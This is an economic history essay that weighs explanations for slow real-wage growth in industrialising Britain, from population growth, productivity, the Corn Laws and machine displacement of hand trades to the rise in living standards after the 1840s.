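Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, explain slow wage growth much as Malthus did. Their simplest equation for the real wage W is:

W = (1 − α) × B × (Z ÷ L)^α

Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and B is *total factor productivity*, a measure of how much people can produce from given amounts of labour, land and capital. The constant α determines how far wages fall when more people share the same land.

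Separating the effect of productivity on wages from that of population requires a change in population that wages did not cause. The Black Death of 1348 was such a change. It killed about a third of the English, and wages rose. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α (the sensitivity of wages to population) of 0.70, which means that 10 percent more people would lower wages by about 6.5 percent if productivity stayed the same. If population grew by 10 percent and wages did not fall, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

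In 1630 England had almost the same population and the same real wage as in 1300, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity had not grown in between. After that, population and wages could both rise. In their full model, which adds capital, productivity grew 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. But England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and most of the early gains in productivity went into supporting more people at about the same wage.

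In this account, the pause ends because land becomes less important in production. Rents rose only modestly after 1760 while the workforce and the capital stock grew enormously, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. At the lower weight, a 10 percent increase in population would have lowered wages by about 4 percent instead of 6.5. Their low estimate of productivity growth depends heavily on this inferred decline. If they hold land's weight constant, they estimate productivity growth of 16 percent a decade after 1800 instead of 5.

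They mainly use Clark's wages for unskilled building workers, which fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 and then rose sharply, so the pause also comes rather early. They acknowledge that it lasts a few decades longer with Feinstein's or Allen's wages.

Crafts concludes from a simpler calculation that the population growth of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 percent in earlier times. Population grew by about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 and 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, but the pre-industrial economy could absorb only a little under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 there were about 35 percent more people than growth at that limit would have produced. Crafts and Terence Mills had earlier estimated that each extra 1 percent of population cut wages by about 0.7 percent, which agrees with the figure from the Black Death. Multiplying 35 by 0.7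 gives his 25 percent, though compounding the effect gives 19 percent. Real wages instead rose by almost 12 percent in those fifty years, so he regards the outcome as quite good.

Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, calculate that real earnings in 1840 would have been 93 percent higher without two changes that made the population grow faster. Between 1770 and 1815, changes unrelated to wages raised the birth rate by almost 6 per 1,000, mainly because people married younger and fewer stayed single. Between 1780 and 1830, better control of epidemic disease, especially vaccination against smallpox, lowered the death rate by about 6 per 1,000. The change in births had the larger effect.

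The figure of 93 percent is probably much too high. It relies on an estimate that a 1 percent rise in population cut wages by 1.1 percent, and Crafts and Mills acknowledge that they cannot estimate this effect precisely. At that rate, earnings would have been 93 percent higher only if the population of 1840 had been about 45 percent smaller. If the effect was 0.7 percent instead, a population that small would have raised earnings by about 50 percent.

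Even 0.7 may be too high for 1800. In a simple model of this kind, land's weight should equal the share of national income paid in rent, which was about a fifth in the late eighteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that the two can differ if land and labour are poor substitutes, but this probably explains only part of the gap between a fifth and 0.54. If land and capital each had a weight of a fifth, the extra 35 percent of people would have cut wages by about 7 percent, rather than 19 or 25.

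Faster population growth may itself have been a result of workers' higher yearly incomes. Using the yearly incomes in *Unreal wages?*, which rose as people worked more days, Bouscasse and colleagues find that rising income explains most of the population growth after 1740. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what those incomes would have been without the faster population growth.

Population growth did not lower wages everywhere. Crafts and Mills report that between 1770 and 1840 the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370 percent and real wages there rose by 23 percent. In rural Dorset, population rose by only 80 percent and real wages fell by 25 percent. These figures are rough because they use farm labourers' wages and a national price index. People also moved to Lancashire because it had work. But the contrast suggests that population growth hurt workers mainly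 in places like Dorset, where there was little industry to create jobs.

### Slow technical progress

Crafts thinks that the main reason for slow wage growth was that the economy as a whole improved slowly. His evidence comes from growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output between its causes. It takes the growth of labour, capital and land, weights each by its share of national income, and subtracts the total from the growth of output. What remains is the growth of total factor productivity. For 1800 to 1830, in percent a year:

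1.6 − (0.6 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 1.7 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.38

Output grew by 1.6 percent a year, but 1.22 points of this came from more workers, more capital and a little more land. The remaining 0.38 points came from productivity growth, which is what allows wages, profits and rents to rise together. At that rate, all three could rise by only about 12 percent in thirty years. Workers could have gained more only at the expense of the owners of land and capital.

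Crafts checked the result by adding up the growth of wages, profit rates and rents, which should give the same answer if the data were perfect.

| Productivity growth, percent a year | Allen | Crafts, from output | Crafts, from incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 (from 1760 for Allen, 1770 for Crafts) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

All three columns show faster progress after 1830, but for 1800 to 1830 Allen finds a sharp acceleration and Crafts a small or moderate one. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860 is about 0.5 percent a year, which is closer to Crafts's estimate.

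Wages rose slowly partly because the famous inventions changed only a few industries. Crafts notes that textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851. If productivity grew by 3 percent a year in industries of that size and not at all elsewhere, the national average, weighted by employment for simplicity, would grow by only about 0.4 percent a year. Inventions also needed decades of small improvements before they reached their potential. Of the patents granted between 1702 and 1841, half of the most important ones date from before 1795, but half of the total date from after 1823.

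Steam power is the clearest case. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 Britain's steam engines had a total of only about 165,000 horsepower. The early low-pressure engines burned a great deal of coal, which made them expensive to run, and high-pressure engines did not become general until the second half of the century. Crafts estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, counting both the investment in engines and the improvement of the engines themselves:

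| Period | Contribution of steam, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam raised output per worker by a total of about 0.6 percent over the thirty years to 1830, and by about 8.5 percent between 1850 and 1870. Workers in 1830 could hardly have gained much from steam, because it had added so little to output per worker.

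This seems to conflict with Bouscasse and colleagues, who say that steam power made land less important. But they also reproduce the historian Tony Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, in which coal supplied half of all energy in 1700 and 79 percent in 1800. Steam engines were still few, so most of this coal must have provided heat, much of it in place of firewood. Britain could therefore have begun to escape the limits of its land before steam engines had much effect on output.

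If slow progress held wages down, they should have risen faster once progress sped up, and they did. Real wages grew by only 2 percent in each of the 1810s and 1820s, then by 11 percent in the 1830s and 17 percent in the 1840s. But slow progress also holds back output per worker, so it cannot explain why wages grew more slowly than output per worker.

### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

Expensive food lowers real wages even when money wages stay the same. Around 1830, bread and flour took about 30 percent of a working family's spending. When a harvest failed, people kept buying as much bread as they could, so prices rose steeply. War with France also made importing grain harder and more expensive. Allen attributes this explanation to Mokyr and N. Eugene Savin, who argued for it in 1976. If they were right, real wages should have recovered when peace and good harvests returned.

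Wartime price rises were large, but money wages rose too, so workers lost much less than the rise in living costs suggests. Some years were still very bad. In 1800, a jump in grain prices pushed real earnings well below the level Crafts and Mills's model predicts. But the model's predictions are fairly close in the other years they report, which suggests that the damage from any one bad harvest did not last.

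Real wages did not recover after the war as this explanation predicts. Prices fell sharply, yet on Crafts's figures real wages were only 4 percent higher around 1830 than around 1810. War can help to explain why wages stagnated until 1815, but something else must have kept them low afterwards.

The Corn Laws are an obvious possible cause, because Parliament tightened them in 1815, just as cheap foreign grain might have returned. From 1828 they set a sliding scale of duties that fell as the price of British grain rose, which makes the average tariff hard to measure. Irwin and Chepeliev's *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (2020) uses an estimate of 28 percent, while Williamson estimated 54 percent for the 1830s.

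Estimates of the effect on wages differ even more. Irwin and Chepeliev used an eighteen-industry model of the British economy in 1841 and found that removing the tariff would have raised real wages by about 1 percent. The economic historian Kevin O'Rourke modelled a 29 percent fall in grain prices instead of the end of the tariff, and found a gain of 3 to 6 percent. Williamson found that repeal raised real wages by 12 percent for unskilled workers and 2 percent for skilled workers.

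The main disagreement is about how much repeal would have lowered the price of grain. Williamson assumed that Britain could buy any amount abroad at a fixed price, so repeal would have cut the domestic price by the full tariff. Irwin and Chepeliev assume that Poland and other suppliers would have charged more as Britain bought more. Imports also made up only 10 to 15 percent of the grain Britain used. In their model, the average price of grain therefore falls by 4 percent, or by 5 to 6 percent if buyers treat British and foreign grain as almost the same product.

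A rough check using the 30 percent budget share gives similar answers. A 4 percent fall in the price of bread and flour would cut a family's living costs by 1.2 percent. If foreign prices stayed the same, removing a 54 percent tariff would cut the price by 35 percent and living costs by 10.5 percent, which would raise real wages by about 12 percent. Irwin and Chepeliev's assumption is more realistic, because Britain bought enough to affect foreign prices. The true gain in real wages was probably closer to 1 percent than to 12 percent.

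The repeal of the Corn Laws does not settle whether they had held down real wages, because the potato famine struck at the same time. The price of British wheat rose by 37 percent between 1845 and 1847, even though grain could now be imported more freely.

### Which explanations can be true together

Allen's explanation depends most on the disputed estimates of the labour share. In his model, wages fall behind output because labour's share of income falls. If Crafts is right that the share rose slightly between 1800 and 1840, that fall did not happen.

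Crafts's figures also cast doubt on Allen's explanation of how the pause ended. Allen estimates that investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s, and attributes most of the rise to growing profits. With Allen's income shares, the savings equation predicts a rise from 7.6 percent of output around 1800 to 9.3 percent around 1840. With Crafts's shares, it predicts a slight fall, to 7.3 percent, because rents fell by more than profits rose. Investment could still have reached 11 percent, but only if owners had begun to save a larger part of their income, and the model does not explain why they would.

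Scarce capital may still partly explain the slow growth of wages. Allen's check using the prices of the time shows the labour share falling by five percentage points between 1801 and 1841, and even if only half of that fall was real, his model would help to explain it. Whatever happened to the labour share, capital also had to be spread across a fast-growing workforce, which would have slowed the growth of both wages and output.

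Population growth and slow technical progress probably explain most of the slow growth in real wages. Each made the other more harmful, because progress had to support more people every year before it could raise anyone's pay. Crafts and Mills estimate that the population could grow by 0.4 percent a year without lowering wages before 1760, and by 1.5 percent a year afterwards. Population growth peaked at 1.5 percent around the end of the French wars, which left no room for wages to rise. Wages could rise later, although the population was still growing quickly, because technology was improving faster and land mattered less.

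Population growth alone does not explain why wages fell behind output per worker. In the simple equation that Bouscasse and colleagues use, wages are a fixed fraction of output per worker, so population growth slows the growth of both equally. But the equation treats the economy as if it made a single product. When an economy makes both food and cloth, more people on the same land make food more expensive relative to cloth, and workers who spend most of their pay on food lose more than the output figures suggest. The Corn Laws made this worse by limiting grain imports. Falling cotton prices also raised the price of food relative to cloth.

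On Crafts's figures, such changes in relative prices account for most of the 13 percent shortfall in wages by 1840. The Corn Laws can explain only a small part of the shortfall. According to Irwin and Chepeliev, the tariff was only about 10 percent between 1838 and 1842, because it fell when grain was expensive. Even if abolishing the tariff had lowered the price of bread by its full amount, real wages would have risen by less than 3 percent.

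## Workers whose trades were replaced by machines

A machine could take away most of a worker's income even while average wages rose. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first thought that such losses would soon pass. He told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). He withdrew that view in 1821, in a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

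Ricardo had believed that machines would not reduce the money employers spent on wages. If a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and people bought only twice as many, hosiers would dismiss some workers. But he reasoned that the money that had paid those workers would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else. He later realized that employers might spend that money on the machine instead.

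His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which covers the next year's wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine while the other half produce necessities. At the end of the year he has a machine and necessities worth £7,500 each. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself and has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000 and he still makes £2,000 a year, but he can now pay for 58 percent less labour.

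Ricardo argued that a capitalist who moves money from wages into machinery loses nothing, and so has no reason to avoid doing it. He concluded that workers' belief that machines often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". But he had assumed a sudden invention to make the point clear. In practice, he thought, inventions spread gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings, not money that already pays wages. He also thought cheaper goods would let owners save more and in time employ more people. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

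According to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), which summarises Acemoglu and Johnson's work, Ricardo changed his mind about machinery after seeing weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say only that this is likely. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, soon after a wave of weavers' protests, but nobody has identified when he changed his mind, and his chapter on machinery does not mention hand-loom weavers.

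### How machines destroy and create work

Ricardo's example assumes a fixed fund for wages, which few economists now accept. Acemoglu and Johnson reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. An employer's demand for labour depends on how much one more worker would add to output, not on output per worker. An automatic mill with a single caretaker has very high output per worker, but its owner would gain almost nothing by hiring a second.

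When machines take over some of the tasks in a trade, the people who did those tasks lose work. Other effects can make up for this. The product gets cheaper, so people buy more of it and employers need more workers for the tasks that machines can't yet do. Industries that use the product may also grow. New technology can also create new tasks, and Acemoglu and Johnson think this helps workers most. They find few such tasks in Britain before the railways of the 1830s.

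An example with invented numbers shows why one machine can help a trade and the next can ruin it. Suppose a town has 100 textile workers, of whom 80 spin and 20 weave, and a spinning machine lets 4 people do the work of 80. If cloth sales stay the same, 76 people lose their work. If cloth becomes so cheap that sales quadruple, the town needs 16 machine spinners and 80 weavers, so 96 people still have work. Then a power loom lets 8 people do the work of the 80 weavers. Sales would have to quadruple again to keep 96 people at work, and all of them would be minding machines.

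### Hand spinners

Before mechanisation, spinning was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. The historian Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* summarises his 2026 article on how the occupation disappeared. He estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the population, nearly all of them women, with some children.

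Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians estimate how many people it would have taken to spin the country's wool, flax and cotton. The estimate depends on how fine the yarn was and how many hours people spun, and the surviving records rarely give either. Craig Muldrew put the number at over a million in 1750. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, object that Muldrew relied on pamphlets by people with a stake in the trade. They also find that spinning was badly paid and that wages did not rise much before the machines arrived, which counts against Allen's view that expensive labour prompted the invention of the spinning jenny.

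Many women spun only part-time, between seasonal farm jobs, so the loss of work for 700,000 spinners was smaller than the loss of 700,000 full-time jobs. But spinning was the only work many of them could get in winter, and Muldrew thought it often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income.

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took about 2,000 hours of work with Crompton's mule in 1780 and 300 hours with power-assisted mules around 1795. Machines took over wool and flax later. Schneider traces the effect on women through three surveys:

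| Survey | What it found about women's work |
|---|---|
| Arthur Young's tours of England, about 1770 | Work widely available; spinning in more than half of the places described |
| Frederick Eden's study of the poor, 1797 | Little or seasonal work in only a handful of places |
| Replies to the Poor Law Commission, 1834 | Little or irregular work in 34 percent of parishes, seasonal work in 19 percent (partly the same ones), none in 14 percent |

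The 1834 percentages come from 1,563 parishes. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses data on 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, so Schneider's sample includes only about one parish in six. These parishes may not be typical. The commission was investigating poor relief, and parishes with heavy relief bills may have been more willing to reply and more inclined to stress the lack of work. A hamlet's reply also counts as much as a town's, so the 14 percent of parishes with no work for women did not necessarily contain 14 percent of women.

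Schneider deals with part of this problem by comparing places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and only one had little or irregular work. More than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, half had only little or irregular work, and more than 20 percent had seasonal work. The difference can't be because the two surveys covered different kinds of place. But Young noted what he saw as he travelled, while the commissioners sent out questions, and the two methods might give different pictures of the same village.

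Machines clearly ended hand spinning, since it vanished while Britain was making far more yarn than before. It is less clear how much of the shortage of work in 1834 was due to machines. The population had roughly doubled, and men who could not find farm work may have taken jobs that women used to do. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, attributes the lack of work for women and children around Reading in the 1790s to a shortage of wool as well as the decline of spinning. But several parishes told the commissioners, unprompted, that the loss of spinning had left women without work.

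Verdon (1999), in *Changing patterns of female employment in rural England, c. 1790-1890*, concluded from local archives that rural women's work and earnings held steady or perhaps rose between 1790 and 1840, rather than declining. This could be consistent with the evidence of an early decline if women kept their farm work but lost their spinning, or if counties differed, as Verdon found they did. But Verdon's evidence makes it risky to treat the 1834 replies as representative of all rural England.

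The cotton industry had too few jobs for all the hand spinners whom machines displaced across the country. In 1820 the entire industry, including all the hand-loom weavers, employed about 366,000 people, many of them men. This was roughly half the number who had spun by hand in 1770. Even in 1851, by Schneider's count, less than 1 percent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after 1779 because weaving gave work to anyone the machines had displaced, which may be true of the cotton districts.

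Schneider says that nobody can tell how many spinners became unemployed. A woman who was 25 in 1770 would have been 89 in 1834, so the last survey mostly describes women who had never earned a living by hand spinning. By then, the harm came more from the lack of spinning work for these women than from spinners losing their jobs.

### Hand-loom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand. A loom was cheap and the work was easy to learn, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. By some accounts weavers in the good years before 1800 earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Witnesses to a parliamentary committee in 1835 gave a lower figure, nearly 27 shillings a week for 1797 to 1804. The annual estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson use begin in 1806:

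| Year | Hand-loom weavers in cotton | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Their weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | 90,000 | 10s 1d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 126,000 | 10s 4d |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 6s 3d | – | – |

Between 1806 and 1820 weavers' pay fell by 59 percent, and the amount it could buy fell by more than half. Merchants paid them by the piece, so individual earnings varied widely, and many worked longer hours to make up for lower rates. By the 1830s people commonly thought that weavers worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. The witnesses of 1835 wanted help from Parliament, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found similar accounts from people who had no sympathy with the weavers.

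The timing only partly supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that the power loom caused this collapse. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, when 212,000 people wove cotton by hand. Early power looms were hardly faster than hand looms, and even in the mid-1820s each did the work of about seven and a half hand looms. At that later rate, the power looms of 1813 would have replaced only 18,000 weavers. Yet between 1806 and 1815 average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter while factory pay hardly changed, which implies that hand weavers' pay had already fallen by roughly 30 percent.

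Overcrowding in the trade probably explains much of this early fall in pay. The number of weavers almost doubled between 1788 and 1813, and newcomers kept arriving while piece rates dropped. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. Their number rose from 14,150 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833, and weavers' pay fell by another quarter in the 1820s.

Even so, the number of hand-loom weavers barely changed. The historian Hahn notes in *A Myth of Machines* that they still outnumbered power-loom workers by four to one in 1829. Some historians think that weavers valued their independence too much to enter a factory. They also had few other jobs to go to. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Spinning already used machines, and no other industry near the Lancashire weavers was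 growing fast enough to take them in. Most therefore kept weaving even as their incomes fell.

### Machine-breaking and the threshing machine

The best-known workers to attack machines were the Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reports that their motives differed from place to place. In Nottingham they were mainly angry about low wages and working practices, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in disputes with employers. Yorkshire's organised wool-croppers, who finished woollen cloth, were the only group that clearly set out to slow mechanisation.

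Mokyr and colleagues similarly describe the Captain Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history, as directed as much against cheap Irish labour as against threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth later tested how much the machines contributed to the riots.

Farm labourers threshed crops in winter, beating them with a flail to separate the grain from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and it spread quickly after 1810. Each worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as with a flail, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, many of them arson. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission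 passed 252 death sentences.

No list of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines from official farming surveys, then compared the machines' locations with records of the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

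This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or overstate it if parishes with machines differed in other ways that made riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots, and chose soil type. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots. Before 1830, when machines were rarer, heavy soil made no difference to unrest.

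Caprettini and Voth estimate from these differences that each extra machine caused about 6.4 more riots. This figure is hard to take literally, because the average parish had 0.062 known machines, which would imply 0.40 riots per parish caused by machines, and only 0.31 took place. The margin of error is wide enough to allow an effect half as large, in which case machines would still have caused most of the riots. Heavy soil may also have affected riots in other ways, since parishes that grew less wheat probably needed fewer labourers who depended on threshing. The study is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots, but much weaker evidence about how many they caused.

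Machines seem to have led to far fewer riots where other work was nearby. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, so that labourers could still keep a cow or a few sheep. These results fit the idea that labourers rioted where they had no other way to make a living, but Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for the smaller groups of parishes.

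### Bootmakers

The trade of making boots by hand disappeared in England without ruining most of the people in it. In 1851 about 220,000 people, or one English worker in thirty, made boots and shoes. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers who used the new methods could make more than four times as much as hand workers. In at least one district thousands of bootmakers went on strike for over a year to stop the change, as Platypus Economics recounts.

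Clerks sorted Britain's 19th-century census returns into about 800 occupations, which put a man who stitched by hand in the same group as a man who ran a machine. In *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (2022), the economic historian Hillary Vipond explains how to recover the difference from the words people used to describe their own jobs. For example, a "binder" sewed the upper part of a shoe by hand, while a "sewing machinist" did the same work by machine.

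Vipond's later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, finds that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared between 1851 and 1911 and 144,000 new jobs replaced them. Few men who were already bootmakers lost their jobs. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. If a fifth of a trade's members die or retire each decade and nobody joins, two thirds of its jobs disappear in fifty years without any dismissals.

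The census did not record wages, so these results can't show whether the older bootmakers kept their incomes. A census in 1830 would have counted about 240,000 hand-loom weavers at work but would not have shown that they were poor. Women may have done worse than men. Vipond's preliminary results, in AFSEE's *A Shoemaker's Tale*, suggested that about 30,000 female bootmakers lost their work to machines.

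### Why some trades fared worse than others

The pace and size of the change explain part of the difference. Sewing machines and the methods that followed them raised a bootmaker's output about fourfold over several decades, and cheaper boots sold in much larger numbers. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and yarn sales could not grow nearly enough to keep 700,000 people spinning. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the slow pace of change had protected older bootmakers.

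But slow change did not protect the weavers, whose trade took decades to disappear. They suffered largely because people kept joining it. The number of hand-loom weavers rose by 28,000 between 1813 and 1820, while their pay was collapsing. A young man in the 1870s who saw that hand bootmaking had no future could go into a factory, an office or another trade, but a young man in Lancashire in 1815 had far fewer places to go. A gradual decline helps the workers in a trade only if the next generation has better work to go into, and young people who can't find it suffer from the decline themselves. Some writers now make this point about AI and entry-level jobs.

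New work also has to be near the people who need it. Almost half of the new bootmaking jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, while the old craft had employed people in nearly every part of England. The national total hardly changed, but a village bootmaker's son in Devon would have had to move across the country to take one of the new jobs in those two counties.

Employers also often gave the new jobs to different people. Women had done nearly all the hand spinning, but more than half of the factory jobs that Schneider counts went to men and boys. In weaving, by contrast, women and children at power looms replaced skilled men. A married woman who had spun at home between harvests could not easily move to a mill town for work, and neither could a weaver of fifty whom no mill owner wanted to hire.

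### Mokyr's doubts about mass unemployment

Mokyr and colleagues accept that machines caused great distress among hand-loom weavers and other cottage workers. But they hold that large-scale technological unemployment, in which work lost to new technology is not replaced by other work, never occurred during the Industrial Revolution. The machines of the time could do only a few of the tasks people did. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later in entirely new industries, for example as telegraph operators. By the late nineteenth century, most economists had stopped worrying about technological unemployment.

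This is probably right for the economy as a whole. The population of Great Britain grew by more than 70 percent between 1801 and 1841, and most of the additional people found some kind of work. Even Acemoglu and Johnson, who are much gloomier about machines, write that employment grew across many industries and that there was no mass unemployment.

Mokyr and colleagues also point out that workers complained of long hours in the mills, which is odd if machines had left too little work. This is a fair point about men and factory towns, but it has little bearing on the women in farming villages whom Schneider studied. Mokyr and colleagues name weavers and frame knitters, who made stockings, as the cottage workers whose trades factories destroyed. They do not discuss hand spinners, who were much more numerous.

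Schneider's evidence is therefore the most serious challenge to their view. It makes lasting and widespread underemployment among rural women likely, though he cannot quantify it, and the archives Verdon studied suggest that it was not universal. Hundreds of parishes reported that women had little or no work, which is hard to reconcile with some scholars' argument that women gave up paid work because they preferred leisure or housework.

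The weavers fit Mokyr's account better, but only because unemployment is a poor measure of what happened to them. Mokyr and colleagues call the weavers' decline largely "a one-generation affair", and the children of weavers could become engineers. But the decline lasted the whole working life of a man who took up the loom at 20 in 1806, when it paid 20 shillings a week. In 1830 he was 44 and probably still had work, at less than a third of that pay.

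## What raised workers' living standards after the 1840s

British wages were clearly rising by the time a weaver who had started in 1806 reached old age. Some historians and economists think workers gained from industry through markets once productivity and investment were high enough, as in Allen's model. Others, including Acemoglu and Johnson in *Power and Progress* (2023), think workers first had to win bargaining strength and political rights. The order of events offers a partial test, because wages, working hours and health improved at different times and most of the major reforms can be dated.

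### When each improvement came

By Crafts's figures, real wages rose 35 percent between 1830 and 1860, or about 1 percent a year. Growth appears fastest in the 1840s, but grain was expensive in 1840 and cheap in 1850, which exaggerates the rise between those years.

Growth then sped up. Allen estimates that real wages rose by 1.61 percent a year from 1860 to 1900, or 89 percent in all. Other estimates for the later part of this period are lower. The statistician George Wood put the rise between about 1874 and 1900 at 36 percent, a figure that *Wages Earnings and Real Earnings in Teesside* treats as central to the favourable view of late Victorian living standards. The University of Sussex's *Annual growth rates of real earnings, 1873-2001* gives 1 percent a year for 1873 to 1913, but that period includes the years after 1900, when the improvement stalled.

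People also began to buy more of the small luxuries that Mokyr had used to test living standards. The average person used less than 2 pounds of tea a year around 1850 and about 6 pounds in 1900, while sugar consumption roughly tripled. Lower taxes on tea and sugar explain part of the increase.

Working hours fell later, mostly in one short period. Robin Matthews and colleagues estimate that a full-time week averaged about 65 hours in the 1850s and about 56 in the early 1870s, then changed little until the First World War. Figures for weekly or yearly earnings don't include this gain. If a man's weekly pay bought 20 percent more after his week had shortened from 65 hours to 56, each hour of his work bought 39 percent more.

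Life expectancy in the large towns did not improve until the 1870s. *Benefits of Sanitation*, an 1881 article, reported that London's health had barely changed in the thirty years to 1870. It estimated that at least 70,000 Londoners alive at the end of the next decade would have died at the earlier death rates. Infant mortality improved less steadily. In the big provincial towns it rose in the 1890s, when a run of hot summers brought epidemics of diarrhoea, and it fell decisively only after 1900.

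Height was probably among the last measures of living standards to recover. In Roderick Floud and colleagues' series, the shortest men were born around the middle of the century, and they did not finish growing until the 1870s. Like other military records, the series may be skewed by changes in the kind of man who enlisted.

| Measure | When it clearly improved | Major reforms near that time |
|---|---|---|
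| Real wages | 1830s and 1840s, faster after 1860 | Repeal of the Corn Laws, 1846 |
| Working hours | Textile mills around 1850, many other trades in the early 1870s | Ten Hours Act, 1847; Trade Union Act, 1871 |
| Life expectancy in large towns | 1870s | Public Health Acts of 1866, 1872 and 1875 |
| Height | Men born after about 1850 | None with a clear link |

### The poverty that remained

At the end of the century about three in ten people in London and York were still poor. Charles Booth, a shipowner, surveyed London from 1886, relying heavily on school board visitors, who went from house to house and knew most families with children. He counted a family of moderate size as poor if it had no more than about 18 to 21 shillings a week, and found that 30.7 percent of Londoners were poor.

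Seebohm Rowntree surveyed York in 1899 and tried to define poverty more exactly. In *Poverty: A Study of Town Life* (1901) he added up the cost of the cheapest adequate diet, rent, clothing and fuel. A couple with three children needed 21s 8d a week, which left nothing for beer, tobacco, newspapers or fares. About 10 percent of York's people lived in families that earned too little for this budget, a condition Rowntree called "primary poverty". Another 18 percent had enough income on paper but seemed to his investigators to be living in want. The second figure is less reliable because it depends on what the investigators took for signs of want.

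In just over half of the cases of primary poverty, the main earner had a regular job that paid too little. Large families accounted for another 22 percent. Unskilled men in York typically earned 18 to 21 shillings a week, so a labourer with steady work and three children fell below Rowntree's line unless someone else in the family earned.

This is hard to reconcile with the yearly incomes in *Unreal wages?*, which would already have let an unskilled man support a wife and three children respectably in the 1820s. Rent may explain part of the difference, because Rowntree allowed 4 shillings a week for it, nearly a fifth of his budget, while Allen's basket includes only a small amount. But Rowntree's survey still gives reason to doubt that most labourers' families lived comfortably seventy years earlier. Nobody did a similar survey in 1840, so it is impossible to say how far poverty had fallen.

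### Productivity, cheap food and fewer workers

Faster growth in output per worker can explain nearly all of the rise in wages before 1860. On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by 32 percent between 1830 and 1860, almost as much as real wages.

Growth in output per worker cannot explain all of the rise in real wages after 1860. Allen estimates that between 1860 and 1900 output per worker grew by 51 percent, or 1.03 percent a year, while real wages grew by 89 percent, so wages rose by about a quarter relative to output per worker. He also estimates that labour's share of national income rose back to its late eighteenth-century level by around 1900. But he calculates the share using the prices that workers paid, and imported food was making their purchases cheaper. This method may therefore exaggerate labour's gains after 1860, as it probably exaggerated its losses before 1840.

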